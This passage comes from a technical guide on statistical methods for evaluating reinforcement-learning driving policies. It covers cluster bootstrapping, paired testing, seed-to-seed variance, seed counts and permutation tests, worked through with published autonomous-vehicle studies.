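A cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole episodes, accounts for clustering without a separate estimate of ρ. From a test with 45 episodes, a program draws 45 episodes at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the pooled collision rate of this new set and repeats the procedure, for example, 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these rates form the interval. Drawing individual vehicles instead would treat two cars that hit each other as independent failures.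 *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a study of AI safety evaluations, explains that resampling below the cluster level makes intervals too narrow for this reason.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies the method to recorded driving by resampling 150 whole scenes. A variant in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) draws simulation runs, then agents within each run. For traffic, keeping each drawn episode whole is simpler and also keeps colliding cars in the same sample.

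The bootstrap does not work when failures are very rare. If no episode contains a collision, every resampled set has a collision rate of zero, and the interval has no width. The evaluator can then apply the zero-failure bound to episodes. After 45 episodes without a collision, the probability that an episode contains one could still be as high as 6.4%. If every episode with a collision had one two-car crash, up to 0.14% of vehicles would collide. Treating the 4,050 vehicles as independent would give a bound of 0.07%, half as high.

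### Four collisions against eight

In Fan and colleagues' 45 junction episodes, about four of the 4,050 vehicles collided under SIGN-MAPPO and about eight under Conflict-TTC. These counts and the intervals and probabilities below are new calculations from the published collision rates of 0.10% and 0.20%.

If the vehicles were independent, the Poisson intervals for the collision rate would be 0.03% to 0.25% for SIGN-MAPPO and 0.09% to 0.39% for Conflict-TTC. Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it helps to compare the counts directly. If both controllers were equally safe, each of the 12 collisions would be equally likely to occur under either one, and a split at least as uneven as four to eight would occur 39% of the time.

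One controller probably had two crashes and the other four. If the controllers were equally safe, six crashes would split at least this unevenly 69% of the time, so the data do not show which is safer. If the true rates were 0.10% and 0.20%, with two cars in each crash, a test would need about 530 episodes per controller to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, almost 12 times as many as Fan and colleagues ran.

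The 45 episodes are enough to detect large differences. All-Go, the baseline that never stops a CAV, had a collision rate of 6.56%, or about 266 vehicles, and clustering could not reasonably explain the difference between that and four vehicles.

Small counts can also produce misleading differences between test conditions. When Fan and colleagues tested the same policy in other traffic, the collision rate was 0.185% at low demand and 0.099% at high demand. Light traffic is unlikely to be more dangerous. With 45 episodes of at most 90 vehicles each, 0.185% is no more than seven vehicles, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

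### Testing policies on identical traffic

Testing several policies in the same traffic makes their comparison more precise, because no policy gets an easier set of episodes. If X and Y are the failure rates of two policies, the variance of the difference is

var(X − Y) = var(X) + var(Y) − 2·cov(X, Y)

The covariance is positive when both policies tend to fail in the same episodes. Suppose policy A fails in 30 of 1,000 episodes and policy B in 50. With separate traffic for each policy, the difference of 2 percentage points has a standard error of 0.88 points. If the traffic is identical and both policies fail together in 25 episodes, the standard error falls to 0.54 points. Tests with separate traffic would need about 2.6 times as many episodes for the same precision.

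Mu, Zhang and Park (2026), in *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane-Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic*, compared three learned policies and two rule-based ones on a three-lane road. The CAVs tried to form platoons, groups of vehicles that follow one another closely. One fixed seed gave every method the same 100 starting configurations of vehicle positions, speeds and human drivers at each penetration rate. The learned policies had no collisions, while MOBIL, a standard lane-change rule, had collisions in up to 2% of episodes.

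Mu and colleagues go too far when they attribute all differences between methods to the control policy because the traffic was the same. Another 100 configurations could give different counts. The exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 0% to 3.6% for zero failures in 100 episodes, which overlaps with the 0.2% to 7.0% for two failures. Testing both methods on the same configurations doesn't rule out chance either. If the methods were equally safe and only one of them crashed in each of two episodes, it would be MOBIL both times with a probability of one quarter. The learned policies also had an extra safety layer that blocked risky lane changes, while MOBIL relied on its own safety rule, and identical traffic cannot separate the effect of this layer from that of the policy.

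Pairing also works within a single policy. Fan and colleagues tested delayed and lost messages by pairing each impaired episode with an unimpaired one that had the same traffic seed.

Two policies tested with the same seed may soon face different traffic. The seed fixes the sequence of random numbers that the simulator draws. If one policy makes a car wait and another lets it go, the waiting car may use extra random numbers, and every later number then goes to a different driver or decision. The simulated human drivers start to behave differently for reasons unrelated to the policies. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in simulations of disease, where two runs with the same seed quickly lose their correlation once one of them uses a random number that the other does not.

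In a 2020 question, *Different vehicle behavior in same surroundings*, a SUMO user described running a 20-car scenario on its own and then again after a 10-car scenario. One time step into the 20-car scenario, the same human-driven car was travelling at 10.27 m/s in one run and 10.47 m/s in the other, although the user's own car had moved identically. A SUMO developer replied that the earlier scenario had changed the number and order of random draws. Resetting the seed before every episode prevents this carry-over, but it does not prevent runs from diverging within an episode.

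Klein and colleagues solve the problem by giving each type of decision its own sequence of random numbers and each simulated person a fixed place in each sequence. A decision that occurs in both runs then gets the same random number in both. For some applications, this cut the number of simulations needed by a factor of more than ten. SUMO partly does this by using separate random number generators for loading vehicles, random traffic flows, driving behaviour and vehicle devices. Arrivals can therefore match between runs even when the driving behaviour diverges.

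An evaluator can reduce the divergence in SUMO by writing every car's departure time, route and driver parameters into the input files before the test. Setting the Krauss model's σ to 0 also stops human drivers from varying their speed at random. That makes each driver more predictable, so it helps to vary reaction times and desired gaps between drivers.

Even perfectly matched random numbers may not help much in heavy traffic. PTV Group, which makes traffic simulation software, warns that small changes can have large consequences in a saturated network. If one fewer car gets through a green light, a queue can form and grow for the rest of the simulation. Two policies may then fail in different episodes even if they are equally good. This reduces the covariance between their results, so pairing saves fewer episodes, but it does not bias the comparison.

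### Choosing actions at random or by highest probability

Many learned policies give a probability for each action. The test program can either sample, choosing an action at random according to those probabilities, or always take the most probable action. According to *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, sampling tests the policy that was trained, while always taking the most probable action tests a deterministic policy derived from it.

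The two rules can lead to very different driving. Suppose a policy approaching a busy junction chooses an action 40 times before the stop line, giving Stop a probability of 99% and Go 1% each time. Taking the most probable action always results in Stop, while sampling has a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of choosing Go at least once. A single Go could send the car into crossing traffic if it happens at the line, though it does little harm farther back.

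Always taking the most probable action can also cause failures. If a policy waiting at an empty junction assigns a 60% probability to Stop and 40% to Go, the deterministic version never moves and eventually times out. A version that samples an action ten times a second has a 99.4% chance of choosing Go within one second.

The choice matters little when one action is almost certain. *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (2026) reports similar results with both rules for scheduling factory jobs, partly because training had made one action dominant in most decisions.

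Published tests use different rules for choosing actions. Mu and colleagues set random exploration to zero, and Stable-Baselines3 uses deterministic actions by default, but Fan and colleagues' algorithm still samples Stop or Go after training. A test program can be labelled deterministic and still sample at every step, so the evaluator should check the code. The evaluator should test the rule that the vehicle will use on the road and, if possible, also report results for the other rule.

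A policy that samples its actions can succeed in one run and fail in another even in identical traffic. Running 100 traffic seeds ten times each gives 1,000 episodes but only 100 traffic situations, so the ten runs of each seed form a cluster. For estimating an overall failure rate, 1,000 different traffic seeds with one run each are usually better. Repeating a seed helps show whether a particular crash came from a rare choice of action or happens nearly every time. Neither approach shows how another training run would turn out, because every episode uses the same network weights.

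## Training several times and measuring the spread between seeds

To judge a training method, the evaluator trains several policies from scratch, each with a different training seed, tests them all and measures how much their scores differ.

### How a seed changes a policy

A program's random numbers come from a formula that starts from the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. During training, this sequence affects the policy in four ways:

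1. Initial weights. Before training, the program fills the network with random numbers. At the same junction, one untrained network might choose Go 45% of the time and another 55%.
2. Exploration. The policy picks actions at random according to its probabilities. One run may try Go at a safe gap in its first episode, and another only much later.
3. Traffic. Random numbers decide when cars arrive, where they turn and how their drivers behave, so one run may meet many aggressive drivers early on.
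4. Order of updates. The program divides the recorded experience into small batches in random order and adjusts the weights after each one. Every adjustment starts from the weights that the previous batch left, so a different order leads to a different network.

Small differences can grow because the policy produces its own training data. Suppose a safe gap appears in one episode in ten, and an untrained policy uses it one time in ten. The chance of a successful crossing is then 1% per episode, and 37% of runs (0.99¹⁰⁰) have no success in their first 100 episodes. In those runs, Go has led only to penalties, so the policy learns to choose it less often and successes become rarer. An early success has the opposite effect.

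*GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) measured the effect of the seed on a simulated drone that learned to hover. Five runs with the same seed produced identical networks, while the final returns of five runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 7% of their mean. The simulator's seed stayed the same throughout, so this spread came from the learning algorithm's random choices. In a driving task, different traffic in each run would probably add to the spread.

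Five runs with the same seed therefore count as one run. If a training script always uses its default seed, the evaluator will find no spread and may conclude that the method is perfectly reliable.

Some training programs give different results even with the same seed. When Haridevan and colleagues connected the policy to the simulator through a common robotics messaging system, commands arrived after varying delays and repeated flights diverged. These runs are still valid repeats, but nobody can recreate a faulty policy from its seed, so the evaluator has to save every network.

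Starting every run from the same pretrained network removes only the first of the four sources. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained a robot arm to put a ball in a basket by imitating human demonstrations. One of the models, SmolVLA, began every run with the same pretrained weights, and the seed changed only the order of the data and the random noise in training. With 200 demonstrations and ten episodes per seed, the arm never started moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 episodes for the four seeds, a larger difference than chance would normally produce.

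### Training several vehicles at once

Training several CAVs together can increase the spread between seeds, because each one's random choices change the traffic the others learn from. In *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL*, Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues (2020) trained self-driving cars to prevent jams where four lanes narrow to two and then to one. Between 20 and 200 of these cars shared one network, depending on the penetration rate.

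The algorithm stored past experience and reused it many times. A stored step records what happened when a car pulled forward, given how the other cars behaved at the time. By the time the algorithm reuses that step, the other cars have learned to behave differently, so the same action might have a different result. At a penetration rate of 10%, most seeds led to a good policy. At 40%, the average reward fluctuated rapidly during training, probably because of this outdated experience. Whether such a run yields a good policy can depend on when training stops.

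Joint training can also have more than one stable result. Vinitsky and colleagues describe a simple game in which two cars wait at a bottleneck. If both go, they get in each other's way and earn 1 point each. If only one goes, both earn 2, and if neither goes, both earn 0. Either car can go first, and chance events early in a training run may determine which one does.

A small change to the reward also makes a bad arrangement stable, in which both cars wait. If a car stops earning reward once it leaves the road, a car that goes while the other waits gets 0, and the waiting car gets 2. Neither car can then gain by going alone, so a training run can get stuck with both standing still. The researchers avoided this in their own task by sending cars back to the start of the road during training.

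Training can remain stable with more learning vehicles. In *Platoon-Centric Green Light Optimal Speed Advisory Using Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained the CAVs in a line of ten vehicles to time their arrival at traffic lights. The critic used information about the whole line during training, and the reward curves levelled off at every penetration rate from 20% to 80%. The algorithm and the task differ from those in the bottleneck study, so the evaluator has to measure the spread between seeds for each new combination of algorithm and task.

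### Separating training variation from test variation

Suppose a method produces S policies from S training seeds, and each policy drives n test episodes. The average score varies for two reasons. The policies differ in their true success rates, with between-seed variance σ_b². Each policy also succeeds in some episodes and fails in others, with an average within-seed variance σ_w². The variance of the average score is

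var(mean) = σ_b²/S + σ_w²/(S·n)

More test episodes reduce only the second term, while more training seeds reduce both. For a success rate with mean p, the within-seed variance is σ_w² = p(1 − p) − σ_b².

If a method has a mean success rate of 95% and a between-seed standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the within-seed variance is 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.045. With five seeds and 100 episodes each, the variance of the mean is 0.0025/5 + 0.045/500 = 0.00059, so the standard error is √0.00059, or 2.4 points. A pooled calculation treats the 500 episodes as independent and gives a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/500), or only 1.0 point.

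| Training seeds | Episodes per seed | Standard error | Standard error if pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 2.4 points | 1.0 point |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.3 points | 0.3 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1.7 points | 0.7 points |
| 20 | 100 | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |

Running ten times as many test episodes hardly improves the true precision, but it makes the estimate look three times more precise if the episodes from all seeds are pooled. With five seeds and a standard deviation of 5 points between them, the standard error cannot fall below 5/√5 = 2.2 points, however many episodes are run.

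A spread of 5 percentage points between seeds is realistic. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) trained simulated robots from recorded data and found average seed variances between 0.001 and 0.006, which it calls small. These correspond to standard deviations of about 3 to 8 percentage points in success rate.

The formula assumes that each policy drives its own set of test episodes. If all five policies drive the same 100 episodes, an unusually hard set lowers all five scores, and training more seeds does not remove that error. Separate episodes are therefore better for estimating a method's overall success rate, although shared episodes are useful for comparing policies.

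The evaluator can calculate the standard error without knowing either variance, by dividing the standard deviation of the S scores by √S. But that standard deviation overstates the true difference between policies because it includes test noise. The expected variance of the scores is σ_b² + σ_w²/n, which in the example gives a standard deviation of 5.4 points with 100 episodes per policy and 8.4 points with ten. To estimate σ_b², the evaluator can subtract the estimated σ_w²/n from the observed variance. If the result is zero or negative, the tests had too few episodes to detect a difference between the policies.

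Testing the same networks again shows directly how much of the spread between seeds comes from test noise. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) did this with small grid-world tasks and found that test noise made up 16% of the variance between seeds for a network with memory and 37% for one without. Replaying the saved networks with new test seeds changed whether 8 of the 30 runs with memory counted as having learned the task. Cowling tested 12 pairs of ten-episode blocks, using the same network for both blocks in a pair, and the two blocks differed by two successes on average.

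### How many seeds are enough

Averages over five training runs can be misleading. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.0016), as if they came from different algorithms. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split shows that such a difference can occur but not how often it does.

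Henderson and colleagues suggested using a power analysis to choose the number of runs, rather than recommending a fixed number. A power analysis calculates how many runs a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) explained how to do this in *How Many Random Seeds?* and warned that the usual statistical tests can give wrong error rates when the data do not meet the tests' assumptions.

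Faster simulators have since made larger studies practical. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms, most of them designed to limit unsafe behaviour, on eight simulated robot tasks with 20 seeds each. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval, as a percentage of the mean score, fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, and then improved slowly. If it had shrunk only with the square root of the number of seeds, it would have been 57% at five. It probably fell faster because two runs give a poor estimate of the spread, which makes the interval very wide.

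On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because training occasionally failed altogether. Tomilin and colleagues chose ten seeds for their main results.

An evaluator can calculate the expected precision in advance. The half-width of a 95% interval is t·s/√S, where s is the standard deviation of the scores and t is a factor from Student's t distribution that is larger for small samples. The middle column below gives this half-width using the 5.4 points from the example. The last column gives the chance that an evaluator sees no complete training failures if one seed in ten fails this way.

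| Training seeds | Half-width of the 95% interval | Chance of missing a one-in-ten failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 points | 81% |
| 3 | 13 points | 73% |
| 5 | 6.7 points | 59% |
| 10 | 3.9 points | 35% |
| 20 | 2.5 points | 12% |

Two or three seeds are too few for almost any claim about a method. Five give a rough average, but even if all five runs are good, the method could still fail for up to 45% of seeds, at 95% confidence. It takes 29 good runs without a failure to bring that limit below 10%. Ten seeds are a reasonable starting point for a published safety claim, and a method that sometimes fails completely needs more.

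With five seeds, the example's interval runs from 88.3% to 101.7%, but a success rate cannot exceed 100%. Success rates this close to 100% do not follow the bell curve that the formula assumes, so the evaluator should also list the individual scores.

### What driving papers report

In the studies of learned driving already described, the number of training seeds ranges from one to ten. These are too few studies to show how common each number is.

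Yang and colleagues trained each learned method five times and showed the variation between those runs in their reward curves, but not in their safety results. The safety tables give means and standard deviations over five test scenarios with different random seeds. At a penetration rate of 40%, for example, the shortest time to collision was 4.3 ± 0.8 s for their system and 3.8 ± 0.7 s for a version that ignored the following vehicles. Because these standard deviations describe variation between test scenarios, they do not show whether another training run would give a similar time to collision.

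Readers sometimes cannot tell what a reported spread means. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a single car without a radio link to cross a junction. They describe five training runs per method in the text but mention three in the captions of their learning curves. They tested each method in 500 episodes per task and reported, for example, a collision rate of 2.8 ± 1.7% for left turns, without defining the ±.

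The published numbers do not show what the ± measures. All the rates for individual tasks are multiples of 0.2%, which fits 500 episodes per task for each method. One method froze in 0.4 ± 0.1% of right-turn episodes, which is two out of 500. If five policies had each driven 100 of those episodes, two freezes would give a standard deviation between policies of at least 0.5 points, so the ± cannot be the standard deviation between five equally tested policies. A table caption such as "mean and standard deviation over five training seeds, 100 test episodes each" would have made the meaning clear.

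### Choosing the best policy

Vinitsky and colleagues trained 35 policies for each set-up and kept the one with the best result. They trained 35 because their machine had 36 processors and one was needed to manage the others. With the most detailed sensor information and a penetration rate of 40%, the chosen policy let 2,034 vehicles per hour through the bottleneck, compared with about 1,550 without any control. They disclosed the selection and published learning curves for nine of the runs. Someone who trains only once should expect a lower traffic figure than the best of 35, especially at 40%, where training was unstable.

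Choosing the best policy is valid if the claim is only about that policy. A company needs only one good network for its cars and can discard the other 34. It still has to test the chosen network in new episodes, because the policy with the highest score was usually lucky as well as good.

Suppose 35 policies have true success rates that average 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each drives 100 test episodes. The best measured score will be around 93%, but the true success rate of the chosen policy will be only around 88%. About 5 points of its 13-point lead over the average are luck. Testing the chosen policy on 1,000 new episodes would measure its true rate to within about 2 points. The other policies would still average 80%, so neither 93% nor 88% describes a typical training run.

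The test used to select the policy must also distinguish good policies from bad ones. If all 35 policies complete 100 episodes without a collision, their true collision rates could still differ considerably, and choosing by measured collision rate would be no better than choosing at random.

Selection can also be part of a method, as in "train seven policies and keep the best". The evaluator then has to repeat the whole procedure, for example by dividing 35 training runs into five groups of seven and using the tuning scenarios to pick the best policy in each group. The five selected policies' scores in fresh test episodes show how well the procedure works and how much its results vary. Any competing method should get the same number of attempts.

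The same rules apply to checkpoints, the versions of a network that the program saves during training. Cowling always tested the last checkpoint, which avoids having to choose one but puts a method at a disadvantage if it performs best earlier in training. An evaluator can instead use the tuning scenarios to choose a checkpoint for each seed, as long as they apply the same rule to every seed and use new episodes for the final test.

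### Dividing a limited computing budget

Each training run costs much more than a test episode, so the evaluator has to divide the budget between them. If a training run costs C_t and a test episode costs C_e, the most precise average for a given budget comes from testing each policy in

n = (σ_w/σ_b)·√(C_t/C_e)

episodes and spending the rest on more training runs.

Leng and colleagues trained each policy for 10,000 episodes. If a test episode takes as much computation as a training episode, C_t/C_e is 10,000. In the earlier example, σ_w/σ_b is 21.2/5 = 4.2, so each policy should drive about 420 test episodes. A total of 100,000 training and test episodes is then enough for nine training runs and gives a standard error of 1.7 points. Five runs with 10,000 test episodes each would use the same total and give a standard error of 2.2 points.

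Measuring rare events takes more test episodes. For a collision rate of 0.1% with a between-seed standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, σ_w/σ_b is about 63, and the best number of test episodes per policy is about 6,300. An evaluator who wants to measure both success and collisions should use the larger number of episodes if the budget still covers enough training seeds.

The evaluator can plan the work as follows:

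1. Train briefly with the same seed twice and compare the networks. Then check that a different seed changes the initial weights, the exploration, the traffic and the order of updates.
2. Fix the reward weights, the length of training and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. Use separate seeds for this tuning, because settings chosen to suit particular seeds will look better on those seeds than on new ones.
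3. Train about five policies as a pilot and estimate σ_b and σ_w. The estimate of σ_b will be rough. If the true success rates of five policies have a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% interval for σ_b runs from about 3 to 14 points, even without test noise.
4. Calculate n, and divide the budget by the cost of one training run plus n test episodes. The result is the number of seeds.
5. Compare the expected interval with the claim. To detect a difference between two methods, the usual formula is S = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²·σ²/Δ² seeds per method, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and Δ is the difference. It gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which is about training language models, calculates that with a standard deviation of 5 points, a difference of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, 3 points take 44, and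 2 points take about 99.
6. Write down the number of seeds, train them all and report every score, including those of failed runs. Adding seeds until the average looks good would bias the result.

If the budget is too small, it is usually better to drop some planned experiments than to use fewer seeds. Training six variants of a reward with three seeds each takes as much computation as training two variants with nine seeds each, but only the comparison of two variants has much chance of showing which is better. Training may also take less time than expected. Each of Yang and colleagues' training runs took about four hours on a single graphics card, so ten runs would take less than two days. If even five runs are too many, the evaluator can still test the available policies thoroughly and limit the claims to those policies.

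## Deciding whether one training method is safer than another

Suppose ten policies trained with a new method collide less often than ten trained with an older one. The new method may be safer, but better tuning, easier test traffic or lucky training seeds could also explain the difference. A fair comparison deals with these explanations in order:

1. Choose a baseline that differs from the new method only in the feature under test.
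2. Spend equal effort on tuning both methods.
3. Test every policy in the same traffic.
4. Give each training run one score, such as its collision rate, and analyse those scores instead of single episodes.
5. Calculate an interval for the difference between the two average scores.
6. Work out how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

### The main example

Samuel Tetteh and Cody Fleming published the score of every MetaDrive training run in *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (September 2026), so anyone can repeat their analysis. They trained single cars that drive among simulated traffic and exchange no data. The results therefore do not show how the method would work for connected vehicles, but the statistical problems are the same.

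The simulator assigns a cost to collisions, and both methods try to keep this cost within a limit of 25 per episode. The baseline, PPO-Lagrangian, subtracts a weighted cost from the reward. It raises the weight while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below.

The new method adds a bonus to the reward, calculated using CLIP, an existing neural network that measures how well a picture matches a sentence. Every fourth step, CLIP compares an overhead view of the road with four descriptions of safe driving and four of dangerous driving. The bonus is larger when the picture matches the safe descriptions more closely, and it shrinks when the picture matches both groups about equally well.

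The main measure is the catastrophe rate, the share of episodes with a total cost above 100 (four times the budget). Episodes continue after a collision, so the cost can keep growing. An episode with one brief collision may not count as a catastrophe. Traffic density and map size both increase across the three levels, Easy, Medium and Hard.

### Matching the baseline

Tetteh and Fleming also tested the new method on a simulated racing track, where it looked less safe than one baseline but safer than another. Its catastrophe rate was 8.0%, compared with 2.5% for a baseline with matching optimiser settings and 18.3% for one with a quarter as many update passes and a different starting weight for the cost.

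A significance test cannot correct for a mismatch in optimiser settings. The new method's average cost was 22, compared with 109 for the unmatched baseline, and the p-value was 1/56, the smallest possible for five runs against three. But the matched baseline's average cost was 11, lower than the new method's. The small p-value shows that the first two sets of runs differ, but not whether the method or the optimiser settings caused the difference. Tetteh and Fleming regard the track as uninformative about safety in any case, because no policy completed any of its seven stages and cost rose mainly with distance driven.

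For CAVs, a matched baseline also needs the same messages, penetration rate and safety layer, unless one of these is the feature under test.

The methods also need to be compared on the same score. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, June 2026) compares two ways of scoring the pictures on the racing track and reports a rise in return from 21.6 to 63.9 as its largest gain of this kind. The September paper separates the bonus from the rest of the return, and the bonus accounts for 63.6 of the 63.9. Without the bonus, both returns are below 0.4 and differ by less than 0.1.

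An evaluator's own rerun of an older method can also score lower than the figure its developers published. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MOVER*, added a component to an existing driving planner and tested it on 220 routes in CARLA. The planner learned under expert supervision, not by reinforcement learning, but the comparison raises the same questions. The modified planner averaged 96.52 out of 100. The unmodified planner averaged 95.35 in the researchers' own run, while its developers had reported 96.34. Readers need to see both the 1.2-point lead over the rerun and the 0.2-point lead over the published figure.

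### Tuning both methods equally

Researchers can easily try more settings for their own method than for the baseline. In the June paper, the new method had a catastrophe rate of 31% on Hard, compared with 33% for the baseline, PPO-Lagrangian. Tetteh and Fleming then retrained the new method with a starting cost weight of 0.5 instead of 0.001, and its rate fell to 25%. They compared this with PPO-Lagrangian's original 33%, although PPO-Lagrangian has the same setting and might also have improved.

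Giving both methods identical settings does not solve the problem, because a setting that helps one method can harm the other. Li and colleagues compared a component that learns which parts of the scene deserve more weight in planning with a control that weights all parts equally. Two extra training objectives reduced the planner's position error by 22 mm with learned weights but increased it by 39 mm with equal weights. When both versions used the extra objectives, the error was 76 mm lower with learned weights. The difference was only 37 mm when the comparison used the best equal-weight version, which was trained without the extra objectives.

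In a fair comparison, the evaluator tries the same number of hyperparameter settings for each method, with the same number of training seeds per setting and the same tuning scenarios. The evaluator then retrains each method with its best setting and new seeds. This limit on settings puts a method with many hyperparameters at a disadvantage, but anyone who adopts that method will have the same difficulty tuning it.

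### Sensitivity to settings

Some methods work well only with carefully chosen settings. In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) trained CAVs to cross a four-way junction using three safety rewards. Their own reward penalises actions that violate a mathematical safety condition, calculated from the combined actions of the vehicles. The two baselines penalise short distances and short times to collision. The test score over 60 seconds adds 1 for every vehicle that reaches its exit, subtracts 1 for every collision and subtracts a penalty for uncomfortable driving.

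| Safety reward | Settings tried | Mean score | Standard deviation over settings | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety condition | 9 | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 |
| Distance | 24 | −2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Time to collision | 20 | −2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 |

The safety condition has a far better mean score than time-to-collision, but the best time-to-collision policy is only 0.8 behind, which is less than one exit or collision. The evidence that the new reward is easier to tune is therefore stronger than the evidence that it performs better after tuning. The means also depend on which settings the researchers tried, since a wider range would probably include more bad ones. Both of the best time-to-collision settings were at the edge of the range tested, as was the best setting for the safety condition, so better settings for either reward may lie outside it.

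The standard deviations in the table do not measure variation between training seeds. Xu and Alrifaee do not report how many seeds they used per setting. If they trained only one policy per setting, the results mix the effect of the setting with chance differences between training runs.

Training every setting with several seeds separates the effect of the settings from the variation between seeds. For example, if an evaluator trains eight settings with five seeds each, the success rates within a setting might have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, which estimates the variation between seeds. The averages of the eight settings might have a standard deviation of 5 points, but part of that is also seed variation, because each average covers only five runs. Removing that part leaves a standard deviation of √(5² − 4²/5) ≈ 4.7 points due to the settings.

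Sensitivity to settings matters more than seed variance to someone who wants to use the method at a new junction but cannot retune it there.

### An interval for the difference

After tuning, all the final policies drive the same new episodes. In the September study, every MetaDrive policy drove 50 episodes per level with fixed traffic, although the scenarios came from the training pool. On Hard, the comparison rests on ten scores per method, one for each training run. These are the catastrophe rates in percent, from lowest to highest:

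- Baseline: 14, 22, 24, 26, 26, 32, 34, 34, 44, 60
- New method: 6, 10, 12, 18, 20, 20, 20, 24, 24, 40

The averages are 31.6% and 19.4%, a difference of −12.2 points. Tetteh and Fleming calculated a 95% interval for this difference by bootstrapping whole training runs. They resampled each method's ten scores separately and recalculated the difference 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results run from −21.8 to −3.2 points. Treating the 500 episodes per method as independent would give an interval of about −18 to −7 points, which is too narrow.

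| Level | Seeds per method | Baseline | New method | Difference and 95% interval, in points | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +18.7 (+5.3 to +35.3) | 0.20 |
| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | +2.0 (−8.8 to +14.0) | 0.82 |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −12.2 (−21.8 to −3.2) | 0.025 |

The p-values are new calculations from the published seed scores.

On Easy, the resampled interval excludes zero even though the p-value is far from significant. Resampling can only reuse each method's three scores, so it misses much of the range that other seeds would produce. A Student's t interval accounts for this and runs from about −15 to +53 points. On Hard, with ten seeds, the t interval is −22.9 to −1.5 points, close to the resampled one. Resampling over seeds is therefore reasonable with ten runs per method but misleading with three.

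### The exact permutation test

A permutation test assumes that the two methods produce equally good policies. The labels "baseline" and "new method" would then be arbitrary, and any other way of dividing the scores into two groups would have been equally likely. The test calculates the difference between the groups for every possible division, and the p-value is the share of divisions that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

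There are (n₁ + n₂)!/(n₁!·n₂!) ways to divide the combined runs into groups of n₁ and n₂. A one-sided test counts only differences in a direction chosen in advance. If every run of one method beats every run of the other in that direction, only one division is that extreme, so the p-value is 1 divided by the number of possible divisions, the smallest it can be.

| Runs per method | Possible divisions | Smallest one-sided p | Smallest two-sided p |
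|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 1/70 = 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 1/252 = 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 |

With three training runs per method, a two-sided rank test cannot reach the usual 5% significance level, however large the difference. The test needs at least four runs per method, and with four it reaches that level only if every run of one method scores higher than every run of the other.

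On Easy, the baseline's rates were 10, 12 and 20%, and the new method's were 20, 28 and 50%. There are 20 ways to divide these six rates into two groups of three. Because 20% appears in both groups, two of these divisions are as extreme as the real one in the same direction, and two more are as extreme in the opposite direction, so the two-sided p-value is 4/20. The new method did worse with all three seeds, which is concerning, but three seeds are too few to show that it is worse.

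On Hard, 4,686 of the 184,756 divisions (2.5%) give a difference of at least 12.2 points in either direction. This would be significant at the 5% level if Hard were the only comparison. With three independent comparisons at that level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. A simple correction divides 5% by three, which lowers the limit to 1.7%, and the Hard result does not meet it. The result is therefore moderate evidence of an improvement. An evaluator can avoid the correction by naming one main comparison before training starts.

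### Retraining the same method

The September study includes an accidental replication. A second set of runs, with five seeds per level, was meant to test a different bonus setting, but the change never took effect in MetaDrive, so both sets had the same configuration. The second set's catastrophe rates were 25.2% on Easy, 21.2% on Medium and 27.6% on Hard, which differ from the original rates by 7.5, 6.8 and 8.2 percentage points. Across both sets, the rates for individual seeds on Hard ranged from 0% to 48%.

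Differences of this size are normal for so few runs. With a standard deviation of 13 points between seeds, the average of five runs and the average of ten will typically differ by 13·√(1/5 + 1/10) ≈ 7 points. Even for the four seeds that appear in both Hard sets, the pooled rates differed by 11.5 points between the sets, so repeating the seed did not reproduce the result.

Combining both sets shrinks the new method's advantage over the baseline on Hard from 12.2 to 9.5 points. On Medium, it turns a 2.0-point disadvantage into a 1.4-point advantage, and on Easy it reduces the disadvantage from 18.7 to 14.0 points.

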